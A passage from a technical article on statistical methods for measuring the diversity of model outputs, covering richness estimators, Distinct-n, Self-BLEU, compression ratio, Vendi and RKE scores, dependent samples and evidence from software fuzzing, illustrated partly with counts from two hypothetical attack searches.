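|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% |
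| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064). Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4o named a larger share of its theorems only rarely, which suggests that more remain unseen. They find the estimated order more believable because GPT-4o was trained on more text. The order also reverses under the broader rule, which accepts lemmas, laws and similar results, and GPT-4o's lead is larger there (2,410 against 1,703).

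Under the broader rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 545,000 valid answers and Mistral 7B about 17,000. These totals are estimated by dividing the count of each model's most frequent theorem by its published share. Mistral 7B therefore produced slightly more types from about a thirtieth as many valid answers. KnowSum multiplies each model's own sample by 100, so it compares models after equal numbers of queries, not equal numbers of valid answers.

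The estimates also depend on the prompt and settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. "Total knowledge" here means what a model would eventually produce in response to one prompt, which may be much less than it could produce in response to others.

KnowSum also estimated how many diseases the models could name and how many medical keywords they could retrieve. Two open-ended tasks measured diversity directly, each with 1,000 queries per model. One asked for a possible use of language models, and the other asked for a job a language model might dream of having. In both tasks, seven of the nine models had a seen share between 21% and 25%. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated themselves so much that they produced at most 21 types per task. Li and colleagues conclude that models commonly express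 only a modest part of their potential.

### Testing the estimates at a factor of 100

Li and colleagues tested their method by using a half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new types the rest would contain. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits and found that the predictions were close. This is good evidence for extrapolation factors of 1, 2 and 3, but little evidence for a factor of 100. They could have tested roughly that factor with the same data by using about 300 of the 30,000 queries to predict the other 29,700.

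The theoretical guarantee is not useful when extrapolating that far either. Orlitsky and colleagues note that always guessing half the maximum gives a squared error of at most 0.25 on their scale. At a factor of 100, $n^{-1/t}$ is 0.88 for 600,000 items and 0.93 for 1,000, so their guarantee is weaker than the one for that constant guess.

The choice of 100 rests on the observation that the estimates stopped rising at a factor of about 80. But the formula levels off whatever the data. With k = 6, the number of unseen types that it adds for each singleton is:

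| Extrapolation factor t | Without smoothing | With smoothing, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.36 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.80 |
| No limit | No limit | 6 |

As t grows, the weight on singletons approaches k, and the other weights also approach fixed values. The estimate therefore levels off whether or not the model is running out of theorems.

The remaining weights are large and alternate in sign. For the two GPT models on theorems, k is 8, and the first four weights at a factor of 100 are +7.7, −26.4, +52.4 and −65.2. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had named one theorem three times instead of four, its estimated total would rise by 118, which is almost all of GPT-4o's lead of 125 under the stricter rule. Six such changes would erase GPT-4o's lead of 707 under the broader rule. In small samples the formula can produce impossible totals, such as −17 types for search B with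 k = 6 and a factor of 100.

Some of the published estimates contradict each other. Every result that passes the stricter theorem rule also passes the broader one, so the broader total can't be smaller. Yet DeepSeek-V3's estimate falls from 241 under the stricter rule to 203 under the broader one, and Gemini's falls from 515 to 478. Mistral's estimate is 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but 1,276 for all diseases. This can happen because types that appeared two or four times have negative weights, so adding more of them lowers the estimate.

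What about the seen share, which is so similar across models? A task in which models answered 340 biomedical questions gives the clearest evidence, because k varied between models. If every type in a sample were a singleton, the seen share would be one divided by one plus the weight on singletons, whatever the model. The reported shares are very close to that value:

| Cut-off k | Weight on a singleton at t = 100 | Seen share if all types were singletons | Reported seen shares |
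|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.80 | 14.7% | Qwen2.5 7B 14.8%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 14.9% |
| 8 | 7.65 | 11.6% | Five models 11.6–11.8%, Llama 3 70B 13.5% |
| 10 | 9.47 | 9.6% | Mistral 7B 9.6% |

Except for Llama 3 70B, the differences between models in this task come almost entirely from the choice of k.

The open-ended tasks used k = 6 for every model, so the cut-off can't create differences between models there, but it keeps the shares within a narrow range. Two invented sources illustrate this when the formula is applied to the average counts that 1,000 answers would produce. The first source has 4,000 equally common types, and the formula gives a seen share of 21%, close to the true 22%. The second has unlimited types, and the number seen grows as $n^{0.75}$. The formula gives it a share of 22%, but 101 times as many answers would show 32 times as many types, so the true share at a factor of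 100 is 3%.

Li and colleagues found that the share also stayed between 20% and 25% for their top six models when they changed the similarity threshold for grouping answers, which they treat as a sign of robustness. But a looser threshold merges many types, and there is no obvious reason why a model should then have shown the same fraction of its types. The formula is a simpler explanation for the constancy, because any long-tailed sample in which about 70% to 80% of the types are singletons produces a share of between 20% and 24%. A model with a seen share of 23% could therefore have shown nearly a quarter of its types or hardly any of them.

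## Word-overlap and similarity scores

Many papers on text generation calculate diversity from the wording of the outputs, or from how similar the outputs are to each other, without first sorting them into types. This avoids disputes about where one type ends and another begins, but most of these scores still change with the amount of text. Some make a larger sample look *less* diverse, the opposite of what happens with richness.

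### Distinct-n

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs, divided by the total number of n-word sequences. Here n is usually one to three, and is not the sample size. "The cat saw the dog" has a distinct-1 score of 4/5. Distinct-1 divides the number of types by the number of items, like the ratio of species to trees in the even woodland, and it falls with more text for the same reason.

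Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, trace the ratio to studies of children's speech, where it dropped as a child talked more. They sampled sets of 2,000 sentences of various lengths from film subtitles and from an artificial distribution of words. In both cases, Distinct-1 fell sharply as sentences got longer, even though the probabilities of the artificial words never changed. A developer can therefore raise a model's score just by making its responses shorter.

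Their replacement, *expectation-adjusted distinct* (EAD), divides the number of different words, N, by the number one would expect among C words if all V words in the vocabulary were equally common:

$$\text{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^C\right]}$$

The denominator is the discovery curve from the first section, with every $p_i$ set to 1/V. Liu and colleagues suggest setting V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT.

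Human ratings of ten methods for training dialogue models agreed more closely with EAD than with distinct-1. The rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.42 for distinct-1 to 0.62 for EAD on one dataset, and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Two methods tied at 2.35 on distinct-1, although their responses averaged 9.93 and 8.67 words. The method with longer responses was higher on EAD, 5.23 to 4.80, and in the human ratings, 5.35 to 5.08. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the instructions told raters that new words are harder to add in a longer sentence and asked them to allow for length, much as EAD does.

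The formula also assumes equally common words, and no language has them. The uneven woodland shows what can go wrong. If its 20 species were the words of a tiny language, with one word making up 81% of all text, the scores would be:

| Words of text | Different words expected | Distinct-1 | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 17.5 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
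| 500 | 19.9 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

EAD nearly triples here although the source stays the same. When the text is much shorter than the vocabulary, the denominator is close to C and EAD behaves like distinct-1, which falls as the text gets longer. When the text is much longer than the vocabulary, the denominator is close to V, so EAD is roughly the number of different words divided by a constant and grows with the sample. In between, the two tendencies can roughly cancel. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed steady on subtitles and Reddit posts but declined with length on Twitter posts, and they advise checking its behaviour on the training data before using it.

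A simpler fix is to count the same number of word sequences for every model. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) draws 40,000 sequences at random for each model. This is rarefaction with word sequences as the items, so the exact rarefaction formula would work here too.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the word sequences in a text also occur in one or more reference texts. *Self-BLEU* is the average BLEU score across a set of outputs, with each output scored using all the others as references. A high value means the outputs repeat each other.

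A word sequence counts as matched if any other output contains it. Adding outputs can therefore create matches but not remove them, so Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of outputs. (BLEU also includes a penalty for short texts, which can disturb this slightly.)

Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks of the same type are word-for-word copies and attacks of different types share no words. Every singleton then scores 0 and every other attack scores 1, so Self-BLEU equals $1-f_1/n$, which is Turing and Good's estimate of sample coverage. Search A scores 0.985 with its 200 successes and search B scores 0.950 with its 40, which makes A look more repetitive. But subsamples of 40 from A would average 0.947, so the two searches score practically the same at equal size, even though B has the higher Hill number at orders 0, 1 and 2. Self-BLEU depends on whether an output has a match, not on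 how many it has, so it barely reflects the concentration of 110 of A's successes in one type.

Self-BLEU is also slow, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of outputs. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) avoids it for this reason, noting that such scores can take impractically long to compute even for a few hundred texts.

### Compression ratio

File compression is a faster way to measure repetition. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. The *compression ratio* is the text's original length divided by its compressed length. Shaib and colleagues, in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), found that it captures similar information to the slower word-overlap scores. They recommend reporting it together with Self-BLEU and the repetition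 of long word sequences, since the three correlate weakly with each other.

With the definition above, a higher ratio means less diversity, and *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* interprets it that way. *SPA* (2026), a paper on teaching models new facts by rewriting source texts, instead states that a lower value means more redundancy. Readers have to check which direction a paper uses before comparing its ratios with another paper's.

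The compression ratio tends to rise with length because a longer text contains more earlier passages for gzip to refer back to. Ten outputs joined into one file will usually have a lower ratio than a hundred outputs from the same model. The ratio eventually levels off because gzip only looks back about 32,000 characters. In a large file, gzip can use one output to compress an identical one only if they are close together, so the order of the outputs can affect the score. Shuffling them several times and averaging the ratios would remove most of that effect.

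The amount of text can differ within a single study. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* measures how varied a model's arguments are for each value, such as fairness, by compressing all the arguments that mention it. Values that come up often tend to supply more text than rare ones, and their compression ratios may be higher for that reason alone.

*SPA* controls both the number of texts and their length. For each of five source articles per benchmark, it collects 105 rewritings from every method, drops texts with fewer than 100 words, and cuts the rest to exactly 100. It calculates the scores separately for each article, then averages them. The scores describe only the first 100 words of each text, so a method whose rewritings begin alike and diverge later would look more repetitive than it is.

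### Mean pairwise distance

Wording is a poor guide to meaning, so many researchers use embeddings instead, the vectors that place similar texts close together. The simplest score of this kind is the average distance between two outputs. If $d(x_i,x_j)$ is the distance between outputs i and j, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

Unlike the other scores in this section, average pairwise distance has the same expected value at every sample size of two or more. As with the corrected Gini–Simpson index, this is because any two outputs in a sample have the same expected distance, so the average over pairs does too. A larger sample only makes the estimate more precise. Researchers can therefore compare 200 outputs with 40 without rarefaction.

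This holds only if the average leaves out each output's distance to itself. Some programs average the whole table of distances, including the zeros on its diagonal, which multiplies the expected result by (n − 1)/n. The score is then half what it should be with two outputs, and 0.5% too low with 200.

The mean pairwise distance estimates a quantity called *Rao's quadratic entropy*, after the statistician C. R. Rao:

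$$Q=\sum_{i,j}p_ip_jd_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between types i and j. If the distance is 0 within a type and 1 between types, Q is the Gini–Simpson index. With these distances, search A scores 0.626 and search B scores 0.856, the same as their corrected Gini–Simpson values.

Q also has that index's weakness. With those distances, two equally common types score 0.5, ten score 0.9 and a hundred score 0.99. A model that goes from ten types to a hundred therefore improves its score by only 10%. Converting Q to a Hill number with 1/(1 − Q) recovers the tenfold increase.

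With graded distances, the average also doesn't show how the outputs are arranged. A model that writes two opposite stories equally often, at a distance of 1, has a mean distance of 0.5. So does a model that writes a hundred moderately different stories equally often, all about 0.505 apart. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) make a related criticism in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, that average similarity can miss differences in how much the members of one type vary.

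Scores based on embeddings also tend to fall in a narrow band. Guo and colleagues use cosine distances scaled to run from 0 to 1, so two sentences with a cosine similarity of zero are 0.5 apart. In their benchmark of six models and human writers on five tasks, nearly all the semantic scores lie between 0.41 and 0.48. A seemingly small gap of 0.02 may therefore be a large part of the range in which scores usually fall.

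Such gaps are hard to check against human judgement. Guo and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant, who found that automatic scores differed notably from people's ratings of diversity and that people struggled to rate sets of more than ten responses.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Another option is to average the distance between each output and its nearest neighbour, the most similar other output. This detects near-copies well, because they have close neighbours even when the collection as a whole is spread out. But the score shrinks as the sample grows, because each new output may give an existing one a closer neighbour.

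How fast the average distance shrinks depends on the number of dimensions in which the outputs vary. If the outputs are spread evenly through d dimensions, the distance falls roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$. Five times as many outputs would reduce it to a fifth of its original value along a line, 45% on a flat surface and 85% in ten dimensions. The right d for a collection of texts is usually unknown, so no simple factor can correct the score.

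If distance is 0 within a type and 1 between types, only singletons have a nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the average nearest-neighbour distance equals $f_1/n$. This is 0.015 for search A and 0.050 for search B. B's score is more than three times A's, but subsamples of 40 from A would average 0.053, slightly above B's score.

### The Vendi score

A more elaborate score combines all the pairwise similarities into an effective number. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), which describes it as the "effective number of unique elements in the sample". The user chooses a similarity function, or *kernel*, that gives 1 for identical outputs. The similarities of all pairs form a table K with n rows and n columns. Dividing K by n and calculating its eigenvalues, $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$, gives numbers that play the part of type shares: for suitable kernels they are never negative,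 and they add up to 1. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i\right)$$

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the outputs have nothing in common, 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose the similarity is 1 for outputs of the same type and 0 for all others. If we list the outputs type by type, K has square blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The block for a type with $x_i$ outputs has one non-zero eigenvalue, $x_i$, and dividing by $n$ gives $x_i/n$. The non-zero eigenvalues are then the observed shares of the types, as Pasarkar and Dieng prove, and the Vendi score is the Hill number of order 1. It is 3.67 for search A and 7.01 for search B.

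The Vendi score therefore inherits the downward bias of the plug-in entropy. It also can't exceed n, because there are only n eigenvalues. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* proves that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as n grows, whatever the kernel. If we leave out one of n + 1 outputs at random, the remaining n have the same mix as the full set when averaged over all the choices. The entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies, so the sets of n can't have more entropy on average than the full set.

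Pasarkar and Dieng extend the score to other orders by putting the eigenvalues into Hill's formula. They point out that the order 1 score can be too low when one kind of item is rare, giving about 3 for a small collection with four kinds, and recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Those orders are also the most sensitive to sample size. With a Gaussian kernel, which is common for embeddings, each distinct output adds a non-zero eigenvalue, so the order 0 score is the number of distinct outputs, which for text is usually n.

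The order 2 version has its own name, the Rényi kernel entropy score or *RKE*. It needs no eigenvalues, since it is one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{RKE}=\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)^2\right]^{-1}$$

With exact-match similarity, RKE is the plug-in Hill number of order 2. The sum includes each output paired with itself, which lowers the score in small samples. As before, the remedy is to leave those pairs out.

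### How many outputs the Vendi score needs

Calculating the Vendi score exactly becomes computationally impractical at a few tens of thousands of outputs. Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that whether the score levels off by then depends on the kernel. With cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, the score for photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, had almost levelled off at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, it was still rising at 20,000. They found the same pattern in photographs of faces, video clips and 400,000 paragraphs that GPT-4 wrote about countries.

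The difference arises because cosine similarity on 768-dimensional embeddings produces at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues, while a Gaussian kernel has no such limit. The first case is like sampling from a source with a known maximum number of types, and the second is like sampling from one that keeps producing new rare types.

Ospanov and Farnia also scored images from two generators, DALL-E 3 and SDXL, made from captions in the MSCOCO collection:

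| Images | Vendi, DALL-E 3 | Vendi, SDXL | Truncated Vendi, DALL-E 3 | Truncated Vendi, SDXL | RKE, DALL-E 3 | RKE, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 239.9 | 187.2 | 239.9 | 187.2 | 13.47 | 10.65 |
| 4,000 | 315.4 | 236.5 | 315.4 | 236.5 | 13.51 | 10.70 |
| 6,000 | 357.2 | 264.8 | 346.3 | 258.2 | 13.56 | 10.70 |
| 8,000 | 392.4 | 289.1 | 354.8 | 265.8 | 13.56 | 10.71 |
| 10,000 | – | 304.4 | – | 267.4 | – | 10.72 |

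DALL-E 3 has a higher Vendi score than SDXL at every sample size measured for both. But comparing 6,000 SDXL images with 2,000 DALL-E 3 images would reverse the order, with scores of 264.8 for SDXL and 239.9 for DALL-E 3. RKE hardly changes with sample size, so the same unequal comparison would give the right order, with 10.70 for SDXL and 13.47 for DALL-E 3.

The *truncated Vendi score* in the table is Ospanov and Farnia's remedy. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and adds an equal share of the discarded total to each, so that they still sum to 1. Ospanov and Farnia prove that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate it, whatever the kernel. For SDXL, the truncated score rises by less than 1% between 8,000 and 10,000 images, while the ordinary score rises by 5%.

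Truncation achieves this stability by changing what the score measures: the truncated score can't exceed t, and it discards most of the information about rare kinds of output. With exact-match similarity and t = 3, search A would score 2.56 and search B 2.99, so B would appear to have reached the maximum. When a sample contains no more than t outputs, truncation changes nothing and the score still depends on sample size, as the table shows at 2,000 and 4,000 images. The method was designed for samples of many thousands and is of little use with 40 successful attacks.

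The mathematical guarantees are also much looser than the experimental results. For a 768-dimensional kernel and 20,000 outputs, the 95% confidence bound on the logarithm of the Vendi score is about 12.5. That logarithm can't exceed ln 768, or 6.6, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound for RKE is more useful, but a measured value of 10.7 from 20,000 outputs would still be compatible with true values from about 7 to 19. The evidence that these scores have settled therefore comes from the flat curves in the experiments.

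But a flat curve doesn't prove that a score measures diversity well. The Gaussian kernel has a *bandwidth*, which sets how far apart two outputs must be before they count as different. Ospanov and Farnia report that a small bandwidth treats near-copies as separate kinds, which inflates the score and slows its convergence. With a large enough bandwidth, 100 images and 1,000 images scored almost the same. If a kernel treated all outputs as identical, the score would be 1 at any sample size. Like the choice of a clustering threshold, the choice of bandwidth gives a researcher room to influence the ranking.

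Computing time limits how large a sample the curves can cover. An exact score took 97 seconds for 10,000 outputs, 631 for 20,000 and 1,868 for 30,000. Two approximations, Nyström and FKEA, handled 70,000 outputs in under three minutes. Ospanov and Farnia show that both estimate the truncated score, so papers that use them on large samples do not report the original Vendi score.

### Image generators and real images

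*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* uses these scores to compare the diversity of generated images with that of real ones. The comparisons are at equal sample sizes of up to 20,000 images, with scores averaged over five random subsets of each size. The generated images scored lower than the real ones at every size.

For ImageNet, the real images had a Vendi score of 2,534, while six generators scored between 1,655 and 2,280. For a collection of faces, the real images scored 513 and the best of eight generators scored 344. The real images matched or exceeded the generated ones under four embedding models, so the gap doesn't depend on a single way of measuring similarity. The samples were equal in size, so unequal sampling doesn't explain the gap either.

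The ranking of the generators is less certain than the gap. On ImageNet, a latent diffusion model came fifth out of six on the Vendi score but first on RKE, with a score of 34.1. The diversity profiles cross because this model's common kinds of image were well balanced, but it apparently produced fewer rare ones.

The paper suggests that finite training sets contribute to the gap. A training set has less entropy than the source it came from, and a generator that imitates the training set may reproduce that lower entropy. As evidence, the paper reports tests of generators trained on less data, in which StyleGAN-XL's Vendi score fell from 2,203 with all of ImageNet to 1,432 with half and 255 with a tenth.

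The tests show that generators trained on less data produce less variety, but the training set's lower entropy can explain only a small part of such a large drop. A tenth of ImageNet is still about 100,000 images. A generator that only replayed them at random would repeat few images in a sample of 20,000 and should score nearly as high as the real collection. Most of the loss must therefore come from how the model learns from a small training set. According to the paper, even the overfitted models did not reproduce their training images well enough to recover the diversity.

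### Subsampling to a common size

Researchers can bring any of these scores to a common sample size by averaging over many random subsets. With exact-match similarity, this is what happens to the two attack searches:

| Score | A, all 200 | A, average for 40 | B, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types divided by items | 0.050 | 0.147 | 0.225 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.985 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
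| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.856 |
| Vendi score | 3.67 | 3.35 | 7.01 |
| RKE | 2.65 | 2.56 | 6.06 |

Subsampling shrinks B's lead on the ratio of types to items from 4.5 times to 1.5 times, and removes it for Self-BLEU and nearest-neighbour distance. It does not change the mean pairwise distance, and it slightly widens B's lead on the Vendi score and RKE. Comparing the full samples can therefore overstate or understate B's lead, depending on the score.

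Comparing samples of equal size makes the ranking fair but still understates large differences, as it does for richness. In Ospanov and Farnia's data, DALL-E 3's Vendi score is 1.28 times SDXL's with 2,000 images each and 1.36 times with 8,000. These scores can't be compared at equal coverage, because coverage is estimated from singletons (types that appear only once) and the scores don't sort outputs into types. The best substitute is to plot each source's score against sample size, which shows whether the curves cross and whether the gap is still growing.

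A subset of 40 items cannot have a Vendi score above 40, so the smaller the subsets, the less the score can distinguish between varied sources. If researchers also equalise text length, as *SPA* does, they discard the end of every long output.

Pasarkar and Dieng mention subsampling for a different purpose, to approximate the Vendi score of a large collection in less time. The bias then matters even with only one source. A subset of 2,000 from the 8,000 DALL-E 3 images would give a score of about 240 instead of 392, and averaging over more subsets of the same size would not bring the score closer to 392. A paper that saves time this way should report the subset size as part of the score.

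## Dependent samples and uncertainty

The estimates so far assume that the items in a sample are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Samples from language models often violate this assumption, because one answer can contain 40 related claims, and an attack search usually bases its next attempt on the results of earlier ones.

### Several items from one answer

Suppose a model can state exactly 20 theorems and lists all of them whenever asked. Twenty independent draws from 20 equally common types would include 12.8 types on average, as in the even woodland, but a single list includes all 20. Every type is then a singleton, so the estimated coverage is zero even though nothing is missing. Repetition within an answer can instead make the sample look more complete than it is. For example, an unusual claim that appears in both the introduction and the conclusion of an essay is counted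 as a doubleton.

New types can also arrive in bursts, as they do in software fuzzing, where each input runs many pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which most inputs run 20 to 30 pieces of code but a few follow a path of about 1,000. When the 100th input takes the long path, the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021 and the Good–Turing estimate $f_1/n$ from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

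Their remedy is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons. That number only rises from 2 to 3, so the estimated chance that the next input reaches new code goes from 2% to 3%. In tests on eight real programs, the median absolute error of this estimate was a fifth of Good–Turing's. The method should work for text too. The share of answers with at least one claim found in no other answer would estimate the chance that the next answer adds a new claim.

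### Prompts pooled in unequal numbers

A pooled sample mixes several sources, and refusals can change the mix. Suppose two models each produce ten equally common types of answer on each of two prompts, with no types shared between the prompts. The first model gives 50 answers to each prompt. The second gives 50 to one prompt but only 10 to the other, because it refuses most requests there. With complete data, the Hill number of order 1 would be 20 for the first model's mix and 15.7 for the second's, although the models are equally varied on both prompts.

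Rarefying the first model's pooled sample to 60 answers doesn't help, because the smaller sample would still contain about 30 answers per prompt. Researchers should instead equalise the models' sample sizes on each prompt, calculate diversity for each prompt separately, and average the results with equal weights. This average describes variety within a prompt. To measure variety across all the prompts, they can pool the equalised samples.

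### Searches that react to their own results

Many attack searches reuse whatever has just worked. Suppose search B's 1,000 attempts came from ten independent runs of 100 attempts each, and its nine types appeared in 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of the runs. If the run that found one of the two singletons had repeated that attack until it had 12 successes of the same type, B would have 51 successes instead of 40, but no new types.

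| Estimate for search B | Rare attack found once | Rare attack repeated 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Singletons (f1) | 2 | 1 |
| Coverage, from successes | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Total types, Chao1 | 10.0 | 9.25 |
| Types found in exactly one run | 2 | 2 |
| Types found in exactly two runs | 2 | 2 |

The repeats make a rare type look like the most common one. The estimated missing mass falls from 4.8% to 1.8%, even though the repeats add no information about the types the search missed. If the search had repeated every success at least once, there would be no singletons, and the estimated coverage would be 100% however many types remained unseen.

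A search that avoids its earlier successes causes the opposite error. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing, but excludes tools that analyse a program to send every input down a new path. Such a tool never finds the same path twice, so all its finds are singletons and don't indicate how many paths remain.

A simple check for repetition is to list the successes in order and compare how often neighbours have the same type with how often two successes picked at random do. In the sample with 12 repeats, random pairs match 14% of the time, while the repeated attack alone makes 11 of the 50 neighbouring pairs (22%) match.

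### Counting runs instead of successes

The last two rows of the table suggest a repair. Instead of counting successes, the researcher records which types appeared in each independent run. Ecologists call these records *incidence data* and use them when a trap or plot, not an individual animal, is the thing they sample at random. Let T be the number of runs, $Y_i$ the number of runs that contain type i, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ the numbers of types found in exactly one run and exactly two runs. The *Chao2* estimator has the same form as Chao1:

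$$\hat S=S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{Q_1^2}{2Q_2}$$

For search B, the estimate is 9 + 0.9 × 4/4 = 9.9 types, with or without the repeats. When $Q_2$ is zero, $Q_1(Q_1-1)/2$ replaces the last fraction. Like Chao1, the estimator gives, on average, a lower bound on the true number of types.

Rarefaction works the same way. The expected number of types in t of the T runs is

$$\hat S(t)=\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{T-Y_i}{t}}{\binom{T}{t}}\right]$$

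On average, five of B's ten runs would contain 7.4 types. However, differences in success rate still affect a comparison at equal numbers of runs. If search A also made ten runs, each would contain about 20 successes, compared with four in each of B's. To compare variety at equal numbers of successes, one can choose run counts that give equal successes on average. Two of A's runs give 40, as many as all ten of B's. If A's types appeared in 10, 10, 9, 6, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 runs, two runs would contain 5.9 types on average, almost the same as the 5.87 from ordinary rarefaction.

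The two methods agree here because A's successes are well spread across its runs. Suppose instead that A's eight successes of one type came from only two runs, and that the types with four, three and two successes each came from a single run. Two runs would then contain only 4.6 types on average. Such a gap between the two curves indicates that successes of the same type cluster in the same runs.

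Incidence data also lose information, since a type counts once per run whether the run found it once or 15 times. Chao and colleagues define Hill numbers for incidence data from each type's share of all the records. At order 2 this gives 6.2 for A and 6.6 for B. The ordinary values were 2.65 and 6.06, with A much lower because more than half of its successes belong to one type. Incidence counts are therefore best for richness and for estimating what is missing, but researchers still need the abundances to find out whether a search is repetitive.

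If there is only one long sequence of results, researchers can compare each item with distant items only. *Estimating stationary mass, frequency by frequency* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2025) builds on a method called WingIt, which leaves out each item's neighbours and checks whether its type occurs elsewhere in the sequence. The share of items with no match estimates the missing mass. If B's 12 repeats come in a row, a window that covers them all gives at least 13/51, or 25%, compared with 1.8% from the ordinary formula. The estimate is high because a search that repeats its rare finds may devote many of its future successes to types nobody has seen yet. But the estimate rests almost entirely on one lucky find. The method also assumes that the source has a stable long-run mix of types and that the influence of earlier results fades, which may not be true of an attacker that keeps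 learning.

Runs are independent only if nothing passes between them. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends restoring the program and its environment to exactly the same state before each test. For an AI agent, this means clearing its memory, files and conversation history. Searches that share a library of successful attacks are not independent, nor are ten pieces cut from one long run. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) likewise treats a whole campaign, started afresh, as one repetition.

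### What three to five runs can show

Runs may be expensive, so a researcher may have only three to five. Three runs have a 73% chance of missing a type that appears in a tenth of all runs. The chance is 59% with five runs and 35% with ten.

Estimates from so few runs are also very coarse. Suppose three runs find eight types: two in every run, two in two runs and four in one run. Chao2 estimates 10.7 types in total. That estimate would fall to 9.0 if one of the four had appeared in a second run, and rise to 16.3 if one of the types found in two runs had appeared in only one. The estimated chance that the next run will find something new can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, because it is the share of the three runs that contain a type found in no other.

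Margins of error are also wide when there are few runs. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the usual 95% interval for an average extends 2.5s on either side with three runs, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten. With three to five runs, it makes more sense to report the number of types found in each run, with the average and range, than to report an estimated total. If the budget is fixed, doing more, shorter runs gives a better estimate of the variation between runs, but they may stop before a slow search reaches its rarer attacks.

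### Evidence from software fuzzing

Fuzzing is the closest field in which researchers have tested these estimates. The items are test inputs, and the types are bugs, branches of the program or paths through it. Many fuzzers are also adaptive, in that they save any input that reaches new code and alter it to produce more inputs.

Böhme tested Chao1 on such a fuzzer, AFL. He ran it ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run, and counted paths. Nobody knew how many paths AFL could reach, so he compared earlier estimates with each run's estimate after 100 hours. After one minute, the average error for a program ranged from 90% too low to 620% too high. It fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But this only shows that the estimates had settled, because the benchmark came from the same formula.

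A harder test is to compare the early estimates with the number of paths AFL later found. Each estimated total below is the average number of paths found after six hours divided by the average Chao1 estimate of the share of all paths found by then.

| Program | Found after 6 hours | Estimated total after 6 hours | Found after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 |
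| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 440 | 456 |

For four of the six programs, AFL had found more paths by 100 hours than the total estimated at six hours. The largest excess was about 20%, for openssl. Böhme continued the libxml2 runs to 800 hours, by which time they had reached 10,846 paths and also passed their early estimate. These results are not surprising, because Chao1 is supposed to be a minimum. However, the ffmpeg estimate was almost a third too high, which shows that an estimator that gives a minimum on average can still be far too high in a particular case.

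Short-term predictions did better, and they could be checked against the true answer. Böhme predicted how many paths AFL would have found 30 minutes to four hours later. During the first 12 hours, the average errors ranged from 20% too low to 50% too high. From 18 hours onwards, they stayed within 2% for all six programs, partly because discovery had slowed by then, so even a prediction of no new paths would often have been close.

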